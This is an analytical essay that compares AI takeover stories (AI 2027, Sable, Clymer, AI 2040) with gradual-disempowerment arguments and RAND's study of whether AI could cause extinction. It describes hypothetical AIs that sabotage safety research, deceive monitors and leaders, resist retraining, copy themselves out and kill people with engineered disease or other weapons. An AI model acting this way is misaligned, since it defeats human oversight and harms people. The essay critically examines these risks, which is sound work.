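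Agent-4 gets caught. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, which suggests it had been quietly sabotaging the work. Somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

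Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and military leaders. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up special zones where AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which a single new AI replaces them both. They secretly design the new AI to serve their own interests. By mid-2030 it finds people are in its way, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

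The special zones are a good answer to Walsh's objection about planning permission and protesters, because governments in an arms race have often pushed such obstacles aside. AI 2027 also avoids claiming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything. Its plot is meant to work even if Agent-5 is no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

The committee's vote is people's chance to stop the disaster, and Kokotajlo has since collected a little evidence about how such a vote might go. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that he polled about 100 people at a talk, roughly 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead, which leaves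 about one month for extra safety work. A show of hands is weak evidence, and people who attend Kokotajlo's talks may share his worries, but the result suggests that the vote in the story isn't far-fetched.

The robot economy is less certain. The authors note that countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, and that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't build other car factories, or the mines and chip plants that supply them. Scripps News notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his schedule for selling humanoid robots. The authors would reply that superintelligences will design and manage the robots in their story. That may be true, but then the growth in robots depends on the earlier growth in intelligence.

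### Where the data run out

*AI 2027* describes its forecast as best supported up to the end of 2026, where it mainly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and *AI 2027* says events could plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster. The takeover comes after October 2027, by which point the story depends on guesses about the plans of systems cleverer than people. *AI 2027* compares this to predicting the chess moves of a much better player.

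AI 2027 assumes that AIs will stop reasoning in English, which could turn out to be wrong in a way that people would notice. In the story, Agent-3 switches to "neuralese", streams of numbers that its developers can't read. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to spot, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

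Critics paid most attention to the dates in *AI 2027*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that this length, called the time horizon, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. It calculates that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 handle software tasks that take a skilled person years.

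In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind this forecast. Much of it concerned the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total time for an endless series of doublings is then

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

So the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, however short it is at the start. The table shows how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, under this assumption and under steady doubling.

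| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | about 11 | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | about 17 | 67 months | 33 months |

Starting with a model 60 times further back delays arrival by almost two years if doublings are steady, but by only about six months if they accelerate. A forecast with accelerating doublings depends very little on how good AI is today and heavily on the assumed acceleration, which a few years of data can't establish.

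The authors defended the general shape of the curve. They argued that an AI able to do any task a person can do has no limit on its time horizon, so the curve must turn sharply upwards at some point if such an AI ever arrives. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when. In July 2025 they added a note that updates to the forecast had pushed its median date back by 1.5 years. In November they explained that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published, not the middle of their range, though many readers had understandably taken the title *AI 2027* to give the expected date. Lifland's own median for an AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding was 2030. In December the authors replaced a graph because they had made a mistake in generating its original curve.

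The later dates undermine the title of *AI 2027* more than its takeover story. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind it, also published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant with several rival AIs. The variant says that many of the same dynamics would play out if the events began in 2030 or 2035, and that the speed of progress after AI takes over AI research matters more. A skeptic can accept that but doubt the speed, because more coders don't help much if everyone is waiting for experiments to finish. *AI 2027* allows for some of this. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times faster than without AI. Whether later models could overcome such bottlenecks within months is still a guess.

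In February 2026, the team published its latest grading of its predictions for 2025. The quantities it had forecast were growing at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, the 32 months from publication to superintelligence in December 2027 would become about 49 months, ending in May 2029. This estimate is crude because the story speeds up as it goes along. The results are respectable for a detailed forecast in a fast-moving field, even though the team graded its own work. But 2025 was the part the team expected to get right, and accuracy there is little evidence about a committee vote in 2027 or a treaty between AIs in 2029.

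Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the ending instead. He thought people would also have much better technology by then, including better defences against disease and hacking, and that individuals should have their own AI systems, loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal. If he's right, personal AI systems would be no safer than OpenBrain's. But the loyalty problem doesn't apply to better air filters and disease detectors, so part of Buterin's objection still holds.

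### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell Sable's story in the second part of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which SuperSummary's study guide lists as "One Extinction Scenario". They are much surer of the ending than of the route. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their main claim as an "easy call": if people build superhuman AI, the default outcome is that they lose control of it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is similarly confident about the outcome but allows for a wide range of dates. MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, but they would be only moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away.

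In the story, a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, thinks in strings of numbers instead of English, and thinks better when it runs on more computers at once. The engineers give it a large set of maths problems and leave it to think for sixteen hours. By morning it has worked out that it wants things its makers don't want, and has found a way to stop its next round of training from changing that.

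Galvanic then lets other businesses use Sable. Sable gets a copy of itself onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control, acquires money, and pays or deceives people into helping it. It still isn't powerful enough to defeat humanity openly. It could try to build a more intelligent successor, but the successor might not share its goals, which is the same alignment problem Agent-4 faces in *AI 2027*. Instead it arranges the release of an engineered disease, which spreads in several waves. People need Sable's help to develop treatments, so they give it more computing power, and robots take over the work of people who have died. Eventually Sable becomes superintelligent, and the remaining people die as it uses up the planet for its own purposes.

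The disease is a clever way to explain why nobody stops Sable. At first nobody knows what Sable is doing, and by the time anyone might want to switch it off, it seems to be the only thing keeping people alive. Sable also needs human workers, so it keeps enough of them alive until the robots are ready. But the story assumes that one AI can hide for a long time while many companies and governments are running powerful AIs of their own.

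Reviewers complained most about the night at Galvanic. The AI's sudden leap in ability comes from a "parallel scaling" technique that the authors made up, and it is exactly the leap their wider argument requires. A more gradual takeover, in which people hand over control because AI is so useful and problems build up slowly, seems at least as plausible and may be harder to stop. In his review, Scott Alexander described this part of the book as science fiction but noted that the authors suitably caveat it as only an example.

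The 80,000 Hours video version is a partial reply, because it keeps the takeover without the breakthrough. AI in Context, which made the video, says in its list of changes that the book gives Sable several abilities that today's best models lack but could plausibly have within a few years. But Galvanic has a much better chance of catching a Sable that reasons in readable text, so the video's story depends on the company being more careless.

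80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* refers viewers to several critiques of the book, including "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. All three work at Mechanize, a start-up whose business is automating work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong. Khlaaf also demands falsifiability, and the complaint fits a story in which the AI looks harmless until it wins. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the first part of the book contains the argument and that the story only shows what its conclusion might look like. That is a fair defence of an illustration, but it means the story gives readers who reject the first part no reason to change their minds.

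### What each story argues for and what it makes up

The table compares the stories on the five details a complete example needs. "Argued" means the authors give reasons for a detail, in the story or elsewhere, and "stipulated" means they only state it.

| | Nanotechnology story | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Lower bound | Forecast | Illustration |
| Source of the goal | Outside the story (argued elsewhere) | Training rewards success more reliably than honesty (argued, with some data from current models) | Training produces unintended wants (argued in the book's first part) |
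| Growth in capability | The AI is already powerful enough (stipulated) | AI automates AI research (data up to early 2025, projected trends to 2026, then guesses) | A new technique and one night of thinking (stipulated) |
| Route to physical power | Molecules made to order, then tiny factories (argued from theoretical designs) | Governments build robot factories in an arms race (argued from historical comparisons) | Money, human helpers, a disease, then robots (mostly stipulated) |
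| Harm | Everyone dies at once (stipulated) | Biological weapons, then drones (stipulated) | Waves of disease, then the loss of a habitable planet (stipulated) |
| Why nobody stops it | Nobody knows until it's over (stipulated) | Inconclusive evidence and a rival two months behind (argued, with tabletop exercises) | It hides, then people depend on it (stipulated) |

Only *AI 2027* uses trend data for the growth in AI capability, and its data stop before the takeover starts. All three stories assume the harm without establishing whether a disease or a nuclear war could kill everyone.

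Other writers have changed one or two of these details. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) also starts from an AI company that automates its own research, but an engineered mould and a conventional war between humans kill most people. The AI's goal has a new source in a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen. An AI still in training has read so much online about dangerous AI that it considers whether it might be Clippy, the nickname for the paperclip maximiser, and starts to act the part. It spreads by hacking, and near the end nuclear missiles launch all over the world. The endings differ so much partly because the writers put most of their effort into how AI becomes powerful and treated the killing almost as an afterthought.

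### What AI 2040 adds

In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that is mostly about preventing a takeover. They describe it as a recommendation and "not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China delay it to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and compares it with four other possible American responses. The team argues that most AI policy proposals fail when somebody tries to write a detailed, believable story in which they succeed. They therefore put their own proposal through that test, which is much the same as the one skeptics set for catastrophe stories.

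ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese account of the plan, gives its timeline. The US and Chinese governments stop the development of new models in 2029, and most countries join the agreement by 2030. For the next five years they hold AI at about the level of top human experts. By 2035 AI does about 85% of all work, and each American receives a dividend of around a million dollars a year. Researchers then spend several years learning to train honest AI and to verify that it is honest. The limits end in 2040, and people can begin to let AI run infrastructure and the armed forces.

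To prevent cheating, AI companies would publish all their research except the models themselves. Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo saying that outsiders could then "check the AI company's homework". Countries would also accept what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's AI hardware. These measures address the point where *AI 2027*'s committee failed, because nobody has to worry about a rival two months behind if everyone can verify that the rival has stopped too.

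*AI 2040* also describes what its authors expect without a deal. According to Qubit, they put the chance that misaligned AI literally causes human extinction at 10% to 30%, which may surprise readers who took the race ending to mean that extinction was nearly certain. Another large danger they see is that the AI does obey, and a handful of people, or even one person, control the only army of superintelligences. ITmedia adds a third danger, that countries falling behind attack the leader's data centres or start a war before it can use its advantage.

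Despite this detail, CNN's reporter found the takeover vague, writing in the version on Scripps News that even the team's most optimistic scenario "ends with the machine brains taking over at some vague juncture". The complaint is partly fair. *AI 2040* says plainly that humans will probably lose control if the race continues, but most of it covers the plan, and a reader who wants to know how people lose control has to go back to the earlier story. Other readers found the sequel unusually specific. Csaba Tóth, commenting on the announcement, wrote that he had always wanted to know "what is the chain" and that this document mapped it out. He thought the politics were the weak part and asked why the American government wouldn't just take over the AI companies.

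Reed Albergotti raised similar doubts in his column for Semafor's *View*, comparing the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside self-interest for the sake of humanity. Kokotajlo told him that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes it as a minimum standard that voters can compare with any politician's proposal when asking for something better.

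CNN's sentence also conflates two very different endings. In *AI 2027*, the AIs deceive people, arm themselves and attack. In *AI 2040*, there is no attack, and machines end up in charge only if people decide to trust them with control.

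## Can people lose control to AI without any attack?

People could also give up control without ever deciding to trust the machines. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture, without any single attack. Skeptics find the secret plots and exotic weapons in sudden takeover stories hard to believe, and this scenario requires neither. But anyone who proposes it has to explain why billions of people would let it happen over years or decades.

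### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano developed the worry that Kaufman had quoted in 2017 into a longer story, *What failure looks like* (2019). It begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps much more with persuading Bob than with informing him.

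In one of Christiano's examples, a city uses AI to run its police and judges the results by reported crime and by how safe people say they feel. At first both measures improve because there is less crime. Later, the easiest way to improve them further is to suppress complaints, hide failures and give people a false sense of security. Officials notice some of these tricks and choose better measures. But as the tricks get more complicated, officials need AI to find them, and they have to judge that AI by some measure too. Christiano expects the same to happen in companies and legislatures until people can no longer steer society, an outcome he calls "going out with a whimper".

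Christiano also describes a sudden loss of control. Training keeps whatever scores well, and an AI that seeks influence will score well as long as good behaviour is the best way to gain it. Such systems make themselves useful for years. Then a war or a natural disaster makes some automated systems fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that the automated army ignores it. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

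In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that people couldn't simply take back control later. If they have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, nearly all workers will be AIs that don't want people to regain control.

### Critch's automated companies

The bang still has culprits, the influence-seeking AIs. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, tried to write stories without one. ("Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors.)

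In the main story, software companies sell an AI assistant for managers, who find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, start trading mostly with each other because they can make deals faster. Within a few years they need hardly any human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are bad for humans, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies carry on until there is too little farmland, drinking water or oxygen for people to survive.

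Critch explains why the usual safeguards fail. Courts look for harm to consumers, but consumers are getting very good bargains. Regulators lose track of the money when the companies switch to purely digital currencies. In another version, regulators demand detailed reports, but the economies of countries with looser rules boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Closing the companies would then mean a civil war against them and the people who rely on them.

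The outcome is the same whether AI replaces managers or engineers first, because competition keeps pushing companies to automate. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who leads. He concludes that repairing one AI system or closing one company wouldn't be enough to stop the process.

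Competition explains why the companies in Critch's story automate, but it explains less well why they use up the oxygen people need. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could be just as automated and trade just as quickly, and it would have reason to preserve the oxygen its shareholders breathe. Critch's story avoids this problem by stipulating that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, so it depends on misalignment even though it has no villain.

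### Why governments and markets need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts by asking why governments, markets and culture serve people as well as they do. People can vote, boycott and strike, but the paper suggests it may matter more that all these systems need people to take part. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Pay for work has been about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI does the work instead, most of that money stops going to workers unless governments redistribute it.

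Culture has also depended on people, because ideas that badly damage the communities holding them tend to die out with those communities. Once AI systems can also create and spread ideas, a harmful idea no longer needs healthy humans to survive. A small early case is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

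The argument is clearest for governments. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax and can spend 5 of them either on schools, which would raise wages by 10%, or on cheap electricity for data centres, which would raise AI firms' profits by 10%. Suppose also that tax revenue rises in proportion to wages and profits. The figures below are invented.

| | Today | After automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
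| Taxes on wages | 80 | 10 |
| Taxes on AI firms | 20 | 90 |
| Gain from schools, minus their cost | +3 | −4 |
| Gain from cheap electricity, minus its cost | −3 | +4 |

Today the schools pay for themselves, but the cheap electricity doesn't. Automation reverses this, even though nobody in the government has become more selfish. Strikes also lose force, because a strike that wiped out a tenth of the year's wages would cost the government 8 units today but only 1 after automation.

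The government might still pay for the schools because voters want them. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that voters' power would also weaken over time. They point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. This doesn't always happen. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and still is. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse orders. If AI replaces them too, a government has much less reason to fear its citizens.

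Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI firms to pay everyone an income, would shift the burden onto the state. People would come to rely on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people start with 99% of all income. Their income grows by 3% a year, while income that AI systems control grows by 20%. After 30 years, people are about 2.4 times as rich but receive only about half of all income. After 50 years, they are more than four times as rich but receive less than 5%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run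 businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt, large-scale event. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights.

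Christiano's bang fits the accumulative pattern quite well because a shock brings down a society that relies on fragile machines. Kulveit's scenario fits less well because nothing has to collapse. The economy may grow and crime may fall while people have less and less say in what happens.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps gradual loss of control in a flowchart. Capable AI comes into wide use and replaces workers, who then can't afford basic needs. That last step follows only if governments fail to replace the lost wages, and skeptics dispute that they would fail.

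Walsh's point about planning permission is less of a problem for the slow scenarios than for sudden takeovers, because the automated companies can get permits and most people like what they make. People could switch the machines off at first, but the longer they waited, the more they would lose by doing so.

The slow stories still assume very capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a sudden jump in ability, but they do assume that AI will eventually outcompete people at almost every kind of work. A skeptic who doubts that such AI is coming has no more reason to accept this story than the one about Sable.

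### Would people notice and stop it?

A slow process gives people more time to react. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that much of the work on the problem can wait, because people will understand it much better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help.

Jedlička doubts that the public would stay passive. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and that they treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different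 laws and institutions.

This makes it look unlikely that people would lose power gradually and without resistance. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so his examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early.

A lot therefore depends on when people resist. Strikes work best while employers and governments still need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that's right, workers will have the least reason to resist while their wages are rising, which is also when strikes would work best.

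Countries face a similar problem, because one that limits AI on its own may fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively, but they admit that such limits would probably be stopgaps and would need international coordination to work. A 2026 forum post, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, criticises their paper for assuming that today's institutions work well enough to correct their own mistakes. It raises the possibility that people are already unable to recognise the problem and coordinate a response.

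### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson thinks the economic argument has a large gap. People who lose their wages can still own shares, land and the AI companies. If people own the AI systems and the systems serve them, the faster-growing income in the calculation above also goes to them. Even if AIs could earn money and keep it, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give that share to people.

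Davidson expects most people to lose influence to the few who own the capital and control the AI. But he finds it hard to see how competition would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies. They could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to make a deal with each other. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

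Kulveit replied in the comments that owning something or being formally in charge of it may not give a person much control. Property rights work only while a state enforces them. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has little say in how it is spent. Another commenter pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, which makes the monarchy an awkward example of losing control without an attack.

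Kulveit's better reply is to ask whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up just approving its decisions. If it serves the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Perhaps they would, but a leader might also accept an arrangement that kept him rich and powerful for life and let AI take over afterwards.

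Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a story when AI is slightly misaligned. The AI has to be well behaved enough not to seize power, yet bad enough at serving people that their interests slowly lose out. He doubts this would last, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing the problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if every AI does what its developer and user want, because people will voluntarily give AI more and more power.

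Davidson also tried to write the most convincing scenario he could in which people lose control without an attack. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, customers come to prefer AIs that flatter them, and people adopt beliefs that excuse handing over control. He found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still much less worrying than AI that actively seeks power.

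### Is losing influence a catastrophe?

People can have little influence and still live well. Davidson thinks that failing to hand decisions to AI could be a grave mistake if the AI is aligned and more competent than humans. But a permanent loss of influence can count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone stays alive, though someone living comfortably on an AI dividend may disagree.

The case for extinction is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people need a large share of the world's resources to flourish, so permanently losing influence could plausibly end in extinction. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. That estimate is very high given such a brief account of how people would die out. Critch's 2021 story covers the loss of farmland, water and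 oxygen in a single sentence.

Before any such ending, the harms would look like ordinary politics. Christiano accepts this and compares the early stages to companies lobbying against the public interest. He expects thoughtful people to disagree about whether anything is wrong, since many people really will be getting richer. The resemblance to politics makes his story easier to believe than one about microscopic factories. It also makes the story harder to test, because lobbyists already shape laws and a majority of voters already can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off.

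In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, published in February 2025, Kulveit complains that smart people who can discuss other existential risks from AI keep avoiding the core of this argument. Some of them probably do, but they also have little to check, because the argument has no villain and no deadline. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest measures, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of new laws, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. If AI took over most work and decisions while voters kept getting their way for decades, skeptics would have good evidence against the argument.

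## Could an AI actually kill everyone?

The takeover stories mostly assume that a powerful AI could kill everyone, but killing 8 billion people is a separate task and may be much harder than it sounds. Soares means "everyone" literally. He told CNN, in the story on Scripps News, that he was talking about "the last human drawing the last breath". Axios notes that some people who give a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so their numbers aren't comparable.

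*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, is the most careful outside test of the claim that AI could literally kill everyone. RAND is a research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

### How RAND tested the claim

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He was a skeptic, and pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They took three dangers that people often call existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might use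 each one to kill everyone. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to, and they didn't count scenarios that destroyed civilisation but left survivors.

This is close to what Khlaaf asked for, since one good scenario would refute the hypothesis. Showing that all three methods fail would prove less, because an AI might find another. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on such dangers, complained that RAND gave no reason why an AI would stick to these three. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that only might kill everyone isn't enough. Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction.

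### The arithmetic of survivors

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity sounds like the end of the species, but it would leave 800,000 people alive. Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If a share f of the world's 8 billion people die, the number left is

8,000,000,000 × (1 − f)

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
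| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

To leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, an attack would have to kill more than 99.99994% of the world's population, or all but one in 1.6 million. That percentage is of everyone alive, including people who are never infected. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed 1% of the world's population would still leave 80 million people alive.

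Recovery would be harder than the number of survivors suggests. If the 800,000 survivors were spread evenly across the population, a city of a million would have a hundred of them and a town of 10,000 would have one. They would need to find each other, and food, before they could rebuild anything. Remote communities that escaped would do much better, since their members already live together and know how to feed themselves.

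RAND's researchers accept part of this. They expect pockets of people to survive, adapt to harsh conditions and perhaps start again, according to *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a trade-press account in The Sociable that quotes their report at length. But they warn that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could stay high even if enough people survived the attack.

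### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries own just over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team imagined an AI that could launch all of them and concluded that some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

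The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* is more pessimistic. It predicts that soot from burning cities would cause a famine that killed most humans and large animals, in a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs. That prediction is still compatible with RAND's conclusion, because about 80 million people would be left even if 99% died.

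Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told The Debrief that today's weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction, but that a country could plausibly build an arsenal of more and bigger bombs that would. So the reassuring result applies to the warheads that exist now, and an AI that ran a country's factories wouldn't be limited to those.

The Sociable lists three ways the RAND team thought AI might lead to a nuclear launch. A government could deliberately give AI a part in the decision. An AI could deceive the people who decide, either with political messages or with false technical data. Or it could take control of the weapons without permission.

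Khlaaf's objection is about unauthorised control. She told CNN that nuclear facilities are air-gapped, meaning not connected to the public internet, and that engineers build them to a far stricter standard than ordinary software. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in only on a USB drive. That is good evidence that an AI couldn't simply hack its way to a launch, but most takeover stories give the AI human helpers, who could carry in a USB drive. An air gap also wouldn't stop a president from believing a false report.

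Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CNN that "precious few" people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons, or even worry about them. He accepts that AI makes some nuclear dangers worse, but thinks the real risk still comes from the weapons themselves.

Soares replied that he isn't worried about an AI taking "our nukes" but about one that can start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or with something more advanced. Khlaaf's air gaps wouldn't prevent this, and Geist's remark suggests that such an arsenal is physically possible. But the skeptic can now ask how an AI would build a nuclear arsenal from almost nothing, which is much harder to explain than how it would steal one.

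### Disease

Vermeer's team were less sure about disease. Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But in the report, as The Sociable quotes it, the team said they couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and couldn't rule it out.

Their main doubt is whether the AI could kill people who hide. Once communities realised what was happening, some would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find them and kill them by other means. By then, the workers who run power stations and data centres would be dying too, so the AI would probably lose its electricity before it reached the last survivors. The race ending of *AI 2027* avoids this problem because the AI already has a robot economy when it releases the disease.

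Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI would get far enough for any of this to matter. His Lego comparison was about how easily making a virus can go wrong. If making one were easy, he added, drug design would be easy too. He also told CNN that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons on the internet, yet the weapons aren't widespread because laws, police and controls on supplies keep people from making them. If he's right, a lack of knowledge isn't the main thing stopping would-be attackers, so an AI that supplied more knowledge wouldn't change much.

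This is one of the better objections to the disease scenario because it rests on what has actually happened. But that record covers human attackers, and a superintelligence might be far better at deceiving suppliers and officials. A single failure of the controls could also let a contagious disease spread, whereas a chemical weapon harms only the people near it. Many companies are trying to make drug design easy with AI, and if they succeed, Xing's comparison will support the disease scenario instead.

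Larsen imagines an AI tricking a researcher into helping it make a disease. Soares suggested that it could use an automated biological laboratory, which would need no human helper. Either approach might make the disease easier to produce, but neither explains how it would reach communities that cut themselves off.

### Heating the planet

Climate change was the most dangerous of RAND's three cases. Ordinary warming wouldn't cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles if they had to. But industry can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

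Isolation would not protect people in this scenario, because a remote island would heat up along with everywhere else. RAND called the scenario a "true extinction threat" and said it could falsify its hypothesis.

They had found a way for humanity to die out, but they admitted that it was unclear what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to produce chemicals on an enormous scale and hide the purpose from international monitors. An AI that could do this without anyone stopping it would already have a great deal of control over the world's industry.

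### What the AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already building more autonomous systems and have seen AI that can scheme and deceive.

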